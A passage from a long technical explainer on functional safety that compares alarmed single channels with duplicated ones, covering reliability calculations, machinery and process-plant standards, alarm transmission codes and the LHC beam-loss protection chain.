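| Single link, alarm, 30-day repair | 0.0090 | 1 in 110 |
| Single link, 8-hour repair, alarm dead a tenth of the time | 0.0064 | 1 in 160 |
| Pair, both with alarms, 8-hour repair | 0.00012 | 1 in 8,400 |

The alarm makes the single link about 19 times safer, compared with about 10 times for adding a second link without an alarm. Having both is much safer than either alone, so an alarm can replace a second link only where the remaining risk is acceptable.

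Whether an alarmed single link is acceptable also depends on how often leaks occur. With one leak every ten years, the unalarmed link would miss a leak about once in 230 years, the pair of links once in 2,200 years, and the alarmed link once in 4,400 years.

When failure probabilities are small, those of the sensors, the control unit and the valves add to that of the link. If the gas valve has a probability of failure on demand of 0.02, replacing the pair of links with the alarmed single link only lowers the total from 0.0245 to 0.0223, so the money would be better spent on the valve.

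### What could cost the alarmed link its lead

In this example, the alarm misses 5% of failures and 5% of the pair's failures affect both links, so the two designs have the same floor of 0.0022. The difference between them depends on how much overlapping separate failures add to that floor for the pair, and how much repair time adds for the alarmed link.

Overlapping failures add 0.0023. The alarmed link adds the same amount when a repair takes 243 hours, so it is better only if repairs take less than about 10 days. For a link that fails once in a million hours, this limit drops to about a day, because the overlap term falls with the square of the failure rate and the repair term only in proportion to it. Fast repair therefore matters more, relative to a duplicate, when the link is more reliable.

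Failure rates are also uncertain. The 61508 Association warns that similar equipment can easily fail three times more or less often than the norm, depending on its surroundings. Within that range, the alarmed link is still better with an 8-hour repair, but the break-even point can be anywhere from about three days to a month, so it would be unwise to plan for nine-day repairs based on this calculation.

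The pair's owner can also improve it without buying anything, by testing one link in January and the other in July. Their dead periods then overlap less. A common-cause failure is also found sooner if a technician who finds one link dead immediately tests the other. The pair's figure falls to about 0.0025, and the alarmed link is no longer better if repairs take more than a day and a half.

Diagnostic coverage is the other large uncertainty. If it is below about 90%, the pair gives more protection even with 8-hour repairs. For a link made of several parts, overall coverage is an average weighted by how often each part fails dangerously. Suppose the transmitter causes 80% of the dangerous failures and the alarm catches 60% of those, while the cable causes the other 20% and the alarm catches 99% of those. Overall coverage is then only about 68%.

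A failure also counts as covered only if a person or an automatic system acts on the alarm. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on calculating failure rates for machine controls, states that effective diagnostics means both detecting the failure and carrying out the planned safety action. An alarm sent to an unread inbox protects nobody, even if its coverage on paper is 95%.

The alarm can also fail. If it is out of service a tenth of the time, it detects only 85.5% of link failures instead of 95%. The link's probability of failure on demand then rises from 0.0023 to 0.0064, which is worse than that of the unalarmed pair. In this example, the alarmed single link is better than the pair only if the alarm is out of service for less than about 20 days a year.

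That calculation assumes that a failure the alarm misses stays hidden until the annual test, which is true of an alarm that responds only at the moment the signal disappears. An alarm that keeps checking for the signal will detect the broken link as soon as the alarm is working again, so short interruptions to the alarm do far less damage. Building in this repeated check costs almost nothing.

ISO's model of a single channel with a test channel also includes common-cause failures, such as a power cut that disables both the link and its alarm. These failures make the alarm most likely to be out of service when the link fails, so an average like "a tenth of the time" understates the chance that a link failure will go unreported.

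Some failures escape both the alarm and the proof test. They last until someone replaces the part, so the 61508 Association multiplies their rate by half the part's service life. If they make up 1% of the link's dangerous failures and the link stays in service for 20 years, they add 0.0088 to the alarmed link's total, which rises to about 0.011. The pair's total rises to about 0.0056 if only the usual 5% of these failures strike both links together. A fault present in both links from the start, like the blocked dust filters, would defeat the pair as well. It is therefore worth checking, before investing in a better alarm, that the annual test exercises the whole link.

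### What the formulas assume

The formulas use a constant failure rate, which is a fair approximation for equipment in the middle of its life but a poor one for a new link with installation faults or an old one with corroded connectors. Two assumptions that ISO lists for its own model also apply here: repairs are perfect, and systematic failures, such as design and software errors, are left out. If a flaw in the control program makes it misread a particular signal, the error occurs every time that signal arrives, not at a constant rate such as once per 100,000 hours.

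The calculation also assumes that demands are independent of failures. The fire in the earlier example breaks this assumption because it both cracks the gas pipe and burns through a cable. If one leak in a hundred also destroys the link, the probability of failure on demand is at least 0.01, however quickly the technician usually arrives. A second cable on a different route can reduce this risk, but an alarm helps only if it can trigger a response during the leak.

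The formula for the single link also assumes that demands are rare. For functions with more frequent demands, Lundteigen uses a rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. If the link had to act once an hour, it would miss about eight demands in a row during an 8-hour repair. The alarm would be of little use unless it stopped the process.

Another assumption is that the boiler keeps running during the repair. If the owner stops it when the alarm sounds, and stopping it also isolates the gas supply, a leak can't do harm during the repair. The repair term then drops out of the probability of failure on demand, and the repair time counts as downtime.

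Shutting down during an 8-hour repair is hardly worth doing for the link alone. It lowers the probability of failure on demand only from 0.0023 to 0.0022 and adds about 40 minutes of downtime a year on average. With a 30-day repair, the probability falls from 0.0090 to 0.0022, but the downtime averages 60 hours a year. In practice, that means a cold building for a month about once every 12 years, and false alarms would add to the downtime. Lundteigen mentions seabed equipment, where retrieving and replacing a failed device may take weeks or months. In such places, the owner has to choose between a long unprotected period, a long stop and a duplicate, which often looks cheap by comparison.

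### Alarms that come too late

The alarm helps mainly by allowing the link to be repaired before the next leak. If the link fails while gas is already escaping, a technician who arrives in 8 hours is too late. Detecting the failure and responding must together take less time than is left before the gas causes harm.

In the earlier boiler room example, gas from a broken pipe reaches an explosive level in 60 seconds. Suppose the detector senses the gas after 15 seconds, and the link fails at that moment. If the control unit detects the lost signal within 10 seconds and shuts the valve automatically, the valve takes another 5 seconds to close and the gas left in the pipe takes another 10 to escape. The leak then ends within 40 seconds, before the gas reaches an explosive level. If the control unit only sounds a horn, and the person on duty needs five minutes to reach a hand-operated valve, the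 alarm works but doesn't prevent the gas from reaching that level.

How much this matters depends on why the link failed. The chance of a random failure during one particular minute is about one in six million, which is negligible next to 0.0023. The single-failure criterion still requires the analyst to consider that coincidence. This looks excessive if failures are random, but much more reasonable if a leak can cause the failure or if demands last for hours.

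An alarm on the process itself can also come too late. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, examined industrial control systems for cases in which an attacker uses up the safety margin before any alarm sounds. The alarm is then correct and the operators follow the right procedure, but it needs more time or room than the process has left. In other cases, the recovery steps create a new hazard because another part of the plant is already under strain. They found hundreds of such scenarios on three test installations, and engineers at a working fertilizer plant confirmed one there.

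Those numbers don't measure how common the problem is, because the researchers deliberately searched for bad cases. They studied attacks rather than broken links, but the timing argument applies to both. A designer has to set the alarm limit by working backwards from the time recovery takes, because even a high detection rate doesn't show whether alarms come early enough to act on.

### Duplicate or monitor: a train's brake sensor

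In *DPN*, Guo and Zeller (2019), both then at Siemens, compared redundancy with monitoring for a real type of component, the brake warning contact. This sensor detects when a train's brakes have worn too thin, then sends a warning to the driver's dashboard and puts the train into a restricted operating mode.

The study compares a single contact, two contacts, and a single contact with a monitor that catches 90% of its dangerous failures. It considers three monitors with different failure rates. A single contact has a failure rate of 10 FIT (failures per billion hours), a thousandth of the boiler-room link's rate. Monitoring reduces this to 2 FIT, and a second contact reduces it to about 0.00001 FIT.

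Guo and Zeller then gave each design a weighted score for safety, reliability, availability, maintainability and security. The design with two contacts scored 111.11, the full target. A single contact with the most reliable monitor scored 110.31, and a single contact with no extra measure scored 88.91. They chose the design with two contacts.

The near-zero failure rate for two contacts is not credible. In the study's fault tree, both contacts depend on one power supply, so the system's rate could be as low as 0.00001 FIT only if that supply practically never failed. The calculation also omits beta, the fraction of a contact's failures that strike both contacts. If beta were 5%, the pair's rate would be at least 0.5 FIT, which is still better than monitoring, but by at most four times instead of 200,000.

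Safety did not separate the two designs in the final score either, since both got full marks for it. Monitoring lost its points on availability, where the study seems to contain a mistake. At 2 FIT and 24 hours of downtime per failure, the monitored contact is unavailable for about 5 hundred-millionths of the time. The results table gives a figure 100 times higher, probably because someone entered a percentage among fractions. That figure makes the monitored contact's unavailability 20 times that of a contact with no extra measure, when it should be one fifth. The plain contact scored 0.8 out of 1 for availability and the monitored one 0.2. If the monitored contact had scored at least as well as the plain one, the two leading designs would have been almost level. An earlier step in the study, which ranked risks by probability, severity and ease of detection, had even favoured monitoring.

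The study also assumes that every failure lasts 24 hours, even if the monitor misses it. The monitor's reliability therefore hardly affects the results, and a monitor with a failure rate of 10,000 FIT gives almost the same system failure rate as one with 1 FIT. If nobody noticed a dead monitor until an annual test, the 10,000 FIT monitor would be out of service about 4% of the time.

Guo and Zeller may still have made the right choice. With an annual test and a beta of 5%, the formulas above give a probability of failure on demand of about 2 in a million for two unmonitored contacts and 5 in a million for one monitored contact, excluding the power supply. Separate failures of such reliable parts almost never overlap, and repairs add little, so the difference comes mainly from the share of failures left unprotected: the 5% that affect both contacts, or the 10% that the monitor misses. With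 97% monitor coverage, the single contact would have the lower probability of failure.

Their paper also describes the options once the warning comes on. Stopping the train is the obvious safe state, but it makes the train unavailable. If low speed is safe enough, the train can keep running with much less disruption. With some alarmed links, the owner may likewise be able to keep the process running in a way that makes a demand less likely or gives people more time to respond to one.

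## Where do safety standards accept a single channel with an alarm?

Standards in several other fields fall between the nuclear single-failure criterion, which gives no credit for an alarm on a single link, and the boiler-room calculation, which gave it a great deal. They allow one channel instead of two if its failure is detected soon enough and triggers a useful response. "Soon enough" can mean a fraction of a second or a month, depending on the field.

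### Machinery: a working channel and a tester

ISO 13849-1, whose current edition dates from 2023, covers the safety-related controls of machines, such as the circuit that stops a saw when somebody opens its guard. It grades these controls by how rarely they fail dangerously, from performance level a (PL a) to PL e. PL c means fewer than 3 dangerous failures per million hours, PL d fewer than 1 and PL e fewer than 0.1 (Lundteigen, 2026, *Machine Safety*). The designer picks the required level based on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether they could get out of the way.

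The standard also sorts controls into categories by their structure. According to Germany's Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (IFA), a single channel without any testing can reach PL b, or PL c if the designer uses components with a good record in similar applications. Category 2 adds test equipment to the single channel, which raises the maximum to PL d. PL e needs two channels.

A Category 2 control is "single" only in that one channel does the normal work. The test equipment checks that channel and can do more than give a warning, because it has its own output that can stop the machine by another route. IFA points out that the tester and its shut-off path amount to a second channel, so the designer has to guard against common-cause failures here too.

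DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an overview from IFA's parent organisation, explains how the 2023 edition changed some of the conditions. The tests must now detect at least 60% of dangerous failures in each part of the working channel (input, logic and output). The old text referred to checking the safety function as a whole, which some readers could take to mean detecting every fault. The tester's mean time to dangerous failure must also be more than half that of the channel it tests.

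### A hundred tests per demand

The tester has to detect a broken channel before the next demand, so ISO 13849-1 requires at least 100 tests per demand. If people open a guard once a day, that means a test about every 14 minutes.

The ratio is high so that tests find most detectable failures before a demand occurs. With 100 tests per demand, a failure waits on average half a test interval to be detected, which is 1/200 of the average time between demands, so a demand comes before detection for about one detectable failure in 200. With 25 tests per demand, this happens for about one in 50. If tests are only as frequent as demands, it happens for more than one in three.

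Since 2015, the standard has also allowed a ratio as low as 25, provided the designer adds 10% to the calculated failure rate. *The SISTEMA Cookbook 4* (Hauke, Apfeld et al., 2020), a guide to IFA's calculation software, gives an example of a channel that fails dangerously once in 100 years on average, with tests that detect 90% of those failures. With 100 tests per demand, the safety function fails about 230 times per billion hours. With 25 tests per demand, this rises to 250, still comfortably within PL d.

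The difference is small because most of the dangerous failures that get through in this example are ones the tester can never detect. The channel has about 1,140 dangerous failures per billion hours, and 114 of them are undetectable. By the rough count above, the tester would find about another 20 too late at a ratio of 25, compared with 5 at a ratio of 100. Better coverage would therefore improve this machine's safety more than faster tests would.

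The 100-to-1 rule used to apply only to the standard's simplified calculation method, so a designer who used a different method could in principle avoid it. DGUV reports that the rule now applies to Category 2 generally, although the exception for a ratio of 25 remains in an annex.

### Testing at the demand itself

Alternatively, the control can test at the moment of the demand, checking whether its own command has worked and stopping the machine another way if it hasn't. This is acceptable only if the control can detect the fault and stop the machine before the danger reaches somebody.

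Hauke and colleagues describe a hydraulic machine with a single shut-off valve. If the valve fails to close, the control system detects this and switches off the hydraulic pump. The machine takes longer to stop this way, so the designer has to allow for the extra movement, for instance by placing the light curtain that detects people farther from the moving parts. If a safety function has to work continuously, no test rate is high enough, and Category 2 can be used only with a design like this.

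Unlike the boiler-room alarm that only called a technician, this kind of check helps during the very demand that exposes the fault.

### Where a warning is enough

If the required level is PL d, a detected fault must always bring the machine to a safe state, and it must stay there until someone repairs the fault. Up to PL c, a warning may be enough if reaching a safe state is impracticable. IFA gives the example of a power switch whose contacts have welded together. The test equipment can detect that the switch is stuck but may have no other way to cut the power. DGUV's account of the 2023 edition reports no change to this rule.

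So even at the lower levels, the warning is a fallback for awkward cases, and the designer can't choose it just because stopping is inconvenient. At PL d, a single link with an alarm that sounds a horn while work continues does not qualify.

Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, considers letting a machine keep running after a fault only if its controls started with two channels, since the safety function still works on the remaining channel. A Category 2 machine has no comparable backup once its working channel has failed.

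### The saw with one door switch

Lundteigen works through the example of a circular saw whose guard door has a single sensor. When somebody opens the door, the sensor triggers a contactor (a heavy-duty relay) that cuts the power to the blade. The saw can cause serious injury and people often open the door to remove metal shavings, but the blade is visible and there is room to step back. The required performance level is therefore PL d, and she chooses Category 2.

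In one version of the example, people open the door once a minute during a 16-hour working day. The channel then has a mean time to dangerous failure of about 52 years, and the tests detect 73.6% of its dangerous failures. Lundteigen calls this coverage medium and accepts the design, but her table defines medium coverage as 90% to 99% and allows only PL c for coverage between 60% and 90%. By direct calculation, about 580 dangerous failures per billion hours would go undetected, which is within PL d as long as the saw stops in time after every failure that the tests detect.

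The test rate is a bigger obstacle. IEN Europe's *Taking a Long Term View of Machinery Safety*, a trade article on an older edition, points out that testing a mechanical guard switch means opening and closing the guard. At 100 tests per demand, this saw would need a test every 0.6 seconds. Each test also adds wear to the parts. If every test operated the contactor, the contactor's mean time to dangerous failure would fall from 57 years to about seven months.

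When the door opens, the tester can check that the contactor has cut the power and, if it hasn't, cut it elsewhere. But if the door sensor has failed, nothing else in this circuit can detect that the door is open, so the designer needs another sensor. A switch with two contacts is a poor substitute because one jammed plunger can defeat both. With a second sensor and a second way to cut the power, the saw already has most of a second channel. IEN Europe finds two channels more practical for such guards, and reserves Category 2 mainly for electronics that test themselves and for emergency stops that people rarely use.

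### Process plants: how many faults must the hardware survive?

ISO (2023) limits the machinery standard to functions with frequent or continuous demands. A chemical plant may go for years between demands, so its designers use IEC 61511 and its parent standard, IEC 61508. Both standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). When demands are rare, SIL 1 means a probability of failure on demand below 0.1, SIL 2 below 0.01, SIL 3 below 0.001 and SIL 4 below 0.0001. The level applies to the whole safety function, but the boiler-room link's own probability of failure on demand would be in the SIL 1 range without its alarm (0.044) and the SIL 2 range with it (0.0023).

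A good number does not settle the matter. The standards also set a minimum hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of dangerous failures the hardware must survive. This limits how much a designer can gain from optimistic failure rates. A tolerance of 0 permits a single channel, and a tolerance of 1 requires something like a one-of-two arrangement. PR electronics, an instrument maker, gives these minimums for IEC 61511:

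| Safety integrity level | Rare demands | Frequent or continuous demands |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SIL 2 | 0 | 1 |
| SIL 3 | 1 | 1 |
| SIL 4 | 2 | 2 |

A single channel is acceptable up to SIL 2 if demands are rare, but only up to SIL 1 if they are frequent. The limit is lower for frequent demands because they leave less time to find and repair a fault before the next one.

Whether a channel may be single depends on its SIL and demand rate. The table doesn't include alarms, so a SIL 2 channel with rare demands may be single with or without one. It must still meet the numerical target, and an alarm is an economical way to do that. Without an alarm, the boiler-room link could get below 0.01 if a technician tested it about every 12 weeks instead of once a year.

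### Credit for self-checks

IEC 61508 offers two routes to the required fault tolerance. One of them, Route 2H, uses the same minimums as IEC 61511. The other, Route 1H, gives explicit credit for self-checks. It starts from the safe failure fraction, which is the share of all failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected:

**Safe failure fraction = (safe failures + detected dangerous failures) / all safe and dangerous failures**

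The higher this fraction, the higher the level a single channel may reach. Complex devices, such as those with microprocessors, must meet stricter limits than simple ones whose failure modes are well understood.

| Safe failure fraction | Highest level for one simple device | Highest level for one complex device |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | Not allowed |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |
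| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 2 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |

Suppose a gas detector with a microprocessor has 50 safe and 50 dangerous failures over a long period. Without self-checks, its safe failure fraction is 50%, and it may not be used alone. If self-checks catch 30 of the dangerous failures, the fraction rises to 80% and the detector can be used alone at SIL 1. The self-checks need to catch 40 for SIL 2 and 49 for SIL 3.

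More safe failures raise the fraction even if the detector is no better at detecting gas. Suppose the manufacturer changes the detector so that it has 450 safe failures instead of 50, with the same 50 dangerous ones, of which self-checks still catch 30. The fraction is now 96% and the detector qualifies for SIL 2, but it shuts the boiler down nine times as often. A buyer should therefore look at the rate of undetected dangerous failures as well as the fraction.

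IEC 62061, an alternative to ISO 13849-1 for machines, uses the limits for complex devices. As Lundteigen explains, a failure counts as detected under this standard only if its detection automatically leads to a safe state, for example by stopping the machine. If the detector's self-checks only turn on a warning lamp, its safe failure fraction is back to 50%, so the standard doesn't allow it to be the only channel.

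IEC 61508 similarly limits the credit for diagnostics in a single channel when demands are frequent. The system must detect the fault and reach a safe state before harm can occur, or the checks must run at least 100 times as often as the demands. When demands are rare, detection and repair together must take no longer than the repair time the designer assumed in the calculation. If the owner assumed 8 hours but usually takes a month, the calculation no longer supports the claimed level, even if the alarm works perfectly.

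These rules are in the 2010 edition of the standard's hardware part, which is still in force. IEC registered the final text of a third edition for formal approval on 29 May 2026, and voting is due to close on 13 November. The new edition introduces requirements on diagnostic functions. It also clarifies how to deal with hidden failures in the diagnostics themselves. The consultancy Gofore (2025) hopes this will end a frequent argument during assessments over whether diagnostics need their own diagnostics.

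### Running a plant with a broken part

Process plants are often harder to stop than saws, and stopping them can itself be dangerous. The current edition of IEC 61511, which IEC (2017) amended, has a separate clause on what the system must do after it detects a fault. The owner must take compensating measures that keep the process safe while the faulty part remains in service. If that is impossible, the process must go to a safe state.

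In the boiler room, the owner could post a person with a portable gas detector next to the hand-operated valve. Whether that is enough depends on what the broken part did. The 2003 edition called for the temporary measures for a single channel to reduce the risk at least as much as the working system had. To replace a SIL 2 function, that person would have to fail in fewer than one leak in 100, including leaks at the end of a night shift. That is hard for one person to achieve, and stopping the boiler may well be cheaper than proving they can do it.

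Even so, Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* stresses that not every detected fault requires a shutdown. It gives the example of a Claus reactor, which recovers sulphur from gas, where isolating the oxygen is better than tripping the whole unit. A partial stop can remove the danger with much less disruption.

Kemble (2022), in *Final element failure alarms*, explains that under the alarm standard IEC 62682, an alarm is valid only if it has a defined response that the operator can complete in time for it to take effect. Alarms that protect life also need periodic tests, trained operators and an audit trail when somebody silences them. If such an alarm is out of service for more than one shift, the plant needs a temporary alarm or procedure, unless the harm can no longer occur.

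Kemble, a consultant at ABB, notes that faults in a sensor or in the logic usually trigger the safety function automatically and shut the plant down. His paper covers the harder case of a valve that doesn't close on command. By then the operators' earlier attempts to control the process have generally failed, and the safety system has used up part of the remaining time. An alarm is useful if an operator can still stop the process another way. Otherwise, it may still help people evacuate sooner.

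Kemble says regulators increasingly ask for these alarms because the signals are often there already, but he doesn't argue for or against them. A limit switch on the valve shows only that the mechanism has moved, whereas the operator needs to know that the tank has stopped filling. Each new alarm also requires testing and training, and operators can miss it among the dozens that a shutdown sets off. They may also take silence as proof that everything has closed. These are good reasons to be selective, but they are weaker where the second shut-off is automatic, as in the hydraulic machine.

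### Fire and burglar alarms: how often to check the line

A fire alarm in an empty building is of little use if its signal can't reach the monitoring station. NFPA 72, the US fire alarm code, lets a building use a single communication path unless the local authority or another rule prohibits it. In the 2013 edition, the system must check a single path at least every 60 minutes, and the monitoring station must learn of a failure within the same time. With several paths, 6 hours is enough for each because the others can still carry the alarm. (States and cities adopt different editions, so the one in force locally decides.)

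The previous edition required 5 minutes for a single path and 24 hours for several. The revision cut the ratio between the two from 288 to 6. The same risk calculation seems unlikely to have produced both pairs of figures.

For the single path, the longer interval adds little downtime. Suppose a path fails once a year and the repair takes a day after someone notices. With a check every 5 minutes, the building is cut off for about 24 hours and 2 minutes a year on average. With a check every hour, this rises to 24 and a half hours. Most of that time is the repair, which more frequent checks don't shorten. Hourly checking also doesn't help if the fire burns through the line in its first few minutes.

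The European standard for alarm transmission, EN 50136, defines a range of classes instead of a single limit. Its 2012 edition has six single-path classes, SP1 to SP6, and four dual-path classes, DP1 to DP4. They differ mainly in how quickly the monitoring station must learn of a fault:

| Single path | Reporting time | Dual path | Reporting time for the main path |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP1 | 32 days | DP1 | 25 hours |
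| SP2 | 25 hours | DP2 | 30 minutes |
| SP3 | 30 minutes | DP3 | 3 minutes |
| SP4 | 3 minutes | DP4 | 90 seconds |
| SP5 | 90 seconds | | |
| SP6 | 20 seconds | | |

All six single-path classes are alarmed single links, but if a burglar cuts the line, the failure can go unreported for up to a month under SP1 and up to 20 seconds under SP6. Calling a link "monitored" therefore means little without the interval. The class a building needs depends on standards for the alarm systems themselves, national rules and insurers, not on EN 50136.

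A second path can still deliver the alarm when the main path fails, which fast checking alone can't do. Under SP6, which has a single path, the monitoring station knows within 20 seconds that it has lost contact, but it doesn't know whether there has been a burglary or a network fault. Under DP3, which has a second path, the loss of the main path may take longer to report.

### Criticality alarms: single to avoid false alarms

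ANSI/ANS-8.3 covers criticality accidents, in which material such as enriched uranium starts a nuclear chain reaction and gives off a burst of radiation. The alarm signals people to leave at once. False alarms are also a problem because people can get hurt in a hurried evacuation, and too many false alarms lead people to ignore a real one.

The 1997 edition, which the American Nuclear Society reaffirmed in 2017, lets designers avoid false alarms either by using reliable single detector channels or by requiring two or more detectors to respond at the same time. It adds that in "redundant systems", the failure of one channel must not prevent the system from detecting the accident it is designed for.

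ANS (2020) ruled that the standard permits redundancy but doesn't require it. A user had also asked whether "redundant systems" meant the detectors that have to respond together. The society said no, explained that whether several detectors form a redundant system depends on the design, and referred the user to the dictionary for the meaning of "redundant".

The distinction is between two-of-two and one-of-two voting. In two-of-two voting, both detectors must respond together, which prevents false alarms, but the pair stops working if either detector is lost.

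The ruling is less clear about single channels. ANS states that with either method, failure of any single channel or detector must not prevent compliance with the detection criterion. But if only one detector covers an area, its failure does prevent detection there. The second half of the answer says the requirement applies if the designer has chosen a redundant system, which is hard to reconcile with the first statement. On a cautious reading, a single detector may trigger the alarm by itself, but another must be able to cover for it if it fails. The standard would then allow single channels as a voting method, but not reliance on one detector with a fault alarm.

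### Medical alarms: did the message arrive?

In a hospital, a bedside monitor may pass its alarms to a pager or a screen elsewhere on the ward. IEC 60601-1-8 covers these alarms. Har-El's *Subclause 6.11.2.2*, an annotated copy of the standard's rationale, explains that when staff depend on the remote alarm for treatment decisions, the alarm system must detect whether the message has arrived. If it hasn't, the system must raise a technical alarm to warn the operator.

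This check runs at the moment of demand, like the one in the hydraulic machine. A fire alarm line that passes its hourly check may still fail to deliver the next real alarm, for example because the receiving software rejects that type of message. A confirmation for each message reveals such a fault when the alarm is sent. It can't deliver the alarm, though, so somebody has to be near enough to the bedside to notice the technical alarm. If the nurse is relying on the pager because the room is out of earshot, the warning may sound where the nurse can't hear it.

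With some technologies, the bedside system cannot detect whether the message arrived. The manufacturer must then mark the equipment with a warning not to rely on the remote alarm. According to the rationale, a remote system can be useful even if it doesn't always work. An objection written in Har-El's copy is that the person in charge of the shift will claim in court that the standard allows some alarms to go unheard.

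The objection is fair, because a label costs the manufacturer little and leaves the hospital with the harder task of keeping enough staff within earshot. After a few months in which every message arrives, people are likely to rely on the pager despite the label. Operators in nuclear control rooms can come to rely on nonessential displays in the same way.

### The permissions side by side

| Field | What may be single | How fast its failure must show | What must then happen | Where the permission ends |
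|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery (ISO 13849-1, Category 2) | The working channel, if separate equipment tests it | 100 tests per demand, or 25 with 10% added to the failure rate; otherwise at the demand, before harm occurs | Safe state; up to PL c, a warning if a safe state is impracticable | Above PL d |
| Process plants (IEC 61511) | Sensor, logic or valve | Within the detection and repair time assumed in the calculation | Compensating measures, or a safe state | Above SIL 2 for rare demands, above SIL 1 for frequent ones |
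| Fire alarm transmission (NFPA 72, 2013) | The communication path | 60 minutes | A fault signal at the monitoring station | Where the authority or another rule prohibits it |
| Security alarm transmission (EN 50136, 2012) | The communication path | 20 seconds to 32 days, depending on the class | A fault report to the monitoring station | Where other standards, national rules or insurers require two paths |
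| Criticality alarms (ANSI/ANS-8.3) | The detector channel that triggers the alarm | The paragraph on dependability sets no interval | On the cautious reading, another detector takes over | Where one failure would prevent detection |
| Remote medical alarms (IEC 60601-1-8) | The link to the pager or screen | When a message fails to arrive | A technical alarm | Where the system can't confirm receipt; a warning label must then tell staff not to rely on it |

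Standards for machinery and process plants grade risk, accepting single channels at the lower and middle grades and normally requiring duplicate channels at the top. Route 1H, however, allows a single channel at SIL 3 if almost all failures are safe or detected. How quickly faults must be detected depends on how often the safety function is needed, the time to harm or the planned repair time. At higher required levels in machinery, warning a person is no longer enough and the response must be automatic.

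The alarm networks fit this pattern only loosely. The standards set fixed intervals for them without deriving those times from how fast a fire spreads or how long a burglar needs, and may require only a fault report afterwards. The alarm networks are therefore the weakest precedent for a link on which somebody's life depends, even though they most resemble the ordinary idea of a single link with an alarm.

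## How did the Large Hadron Collider divide duplicated links from single ones?

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) has both duplicated and single links in one protection chain, and its engineers published their reasons and failure estimates. This chain protects the accelerator, while a separate access system protects people. *Risk and Machine Protection for Stored Magnetic and Beam Energies* (Todd and Kwiatkowski, 2016) explains that no law required CERN to protect the machine, so CERN adapted the method of IEC 61508 and applied it less strictly.

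### What the beam can damage, and how fast

The LHC sends two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring. At the design energy, each beam stores 362 megajoules, enough to melt more than half a tonne of copper. Each beam has 2,808 bunches, and Schmidt estimates that losing about 5% of a single bunch in one place could damage equipment. Only the beam dump, a graphite block in a cavern several hundred metres from the ring, can absorb a whole beam. The safe state is therefore an empty ring, with the beam in the dump.

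Much smaller losses can "quench" a superconducting magnet, meaning the coil warms up and stops superconducting. Recovery takes 6 to 10 hours, compared with about a month to replace a damaged magnet. Along most of the ring, the plan was to remove the beam when losses reached about 30% of the quench level, which is far below the damage level.

A proton completes a lap in 89 microseconds. Guaglio (2005), in *Reliability of the Beam Loss Monitors System for the Large Hadron Collider*, a doctoral thesis, sorts losses by how quickly they develop:

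- **Under three laps (267 microseconds):** No monitor can react in time. Collimators, which are blocks of carbon or metal close to the beam, have to absorb the stray protons.
- **Three laps to 10 milliseconds:** The beam-loss monitors are the only system that covers all sources of such losses.
- **Over 10 milliseconds:** The quench protection system, which measures voltages across the magnets, can also trigger a dump.
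- **Several seconds:** Temperature sensors in the cooling system can trigger one too.

So the beam-loss monitors have a backup of a different kind for slow losses, but none for fast ones.

The three-lap limit comes from adding up the delays. *Beam Loss Monitoring for LHC Machine Protection* (Holzer, Dehning and colleagues, 2011) reports tests with beam that measured 100 to 130 microseconds between a deliberate loss and the monitors' request for a dump. The request takes up to about 60 microseconds to reach the dump system, which may then wait a full lap for a gap in the beam. Extracting the beam takes one more lap.

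### From the detector to the beam dump

About 3,600 ionisation chambers, gas-filled tubes half a metre long, sit along the ring, mostly on the outside of the magnets. Lost protons set off a shower of other particles, which produces a current in the gas. Electronics in the tunnel turn the current into digital data and send it through optical fibres to the surface, where a circuit card compares it with the limits. If the loss is too high, the card withdraws the "beam permit", and the interlock system triggers the dump system to remove the beam.

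| Stage | Copies | How staff or the system find a fault | Designers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionisation chamber | One at each position | Electrical test every 24 hours; radioactive source every year or every few years | A gas leak hardly changes the signal |
| Analogue electronics | One | Continuous check for drift; the same 24-hour test | No workable way to split the signal |
| Digital electronics in the tunnel | Three, with voting | Comparison of the copies | Radiation can corrupt one copy |
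| Optical link | Two | Checksums on both lines, compared continuously | The lasers limit the link's reliability |
| Comparison with the limits | One, after a check of both incoming lines | Comparison of settings with a database every 24 hours | One place to check that data and settings match |
| Interlock | Two optical lines for each beam, in opposite directions | Test after every dump | Either line can request a dump, and the shorter route saves time |
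| Dump system | One for each beam; 14 of its 15 extraction magnets are enough | Continuous surveillance and analysis after every dump | No other system can remove the beam |

The analogue electronics are single because CERN found no technical way to split the current while keeping its range of nine orders of magnitude, according to Dehning (2016) in *Beam Loss Monitors at LHC*. The engineers instead chose a circuit with a low failure rate.

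For the 24-hour test, the system varies the chambers' high-voltage supply, which produces a small current in each chamber. This checks the whole chain except the ionisation of the gas. If the test is overdue, a counter withdraws the beam permit once the ring is empty, so a beam already in the machine may finish its run, but the next one can't start until the test is done.

The gas in the chamber is the only component that nobody monitors remotely, so a leak could go unnoticed. *Beam Loss Monitoring System for the LHC*, a 2005 design paper by Holzer, Dehning and colleagues, explains that the chamber still measures accurately enough when it fills with air. The air changes the reading just enough for the radioactive source to reveal the leak. The gas can go without a duplicate or an alarm because its most likely failure does not disable the chamber.

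The limits on the surface card are deliberately not duplicated. Each monitor has 384 of them, one for each combination of 12 time intervals and 32 ranges of beam energy. Dehning argues that a single path for settings and measurements leaves fewer ways for the two to become mismatched. A wrong limit would cause a miss even if both optical lines delivered perfect data. To catch wrong limits, CERN compares the stored limits with a reference database and requires two people to sign every change.

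The beam permit fails closed, but the dump system can't do the same for its own faults, because a broken dump system can't remove the beam. *Beam Transfer and Machine Protection* (2016) describes how the system instead dumps the beam while it still can if electricity, cooling or vacuum starts to fail. The firing of fewer than 14 extraction magnets is one of the failures that should never happen in the LHC's lifetime.

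Filippini, Dehning and colleagues calculated in *Reliability Assessment of the LHC Machine Protection System* (2005) that skipping the analysis after each dump would raise the dump system's chance of a dangerous failure from 0.14 to 54 in a million per year, an almost 400-fold increase with the same magnets.

### Did the least reliable stages get the duplicates?

Holzer and colleagues' 2005 paper describes a policy of using reliable components throughout and adding redundancy and voting for the less reliable ones. The optical link fits this policy, since its lasers fail comparatively often and CERN doubled them.

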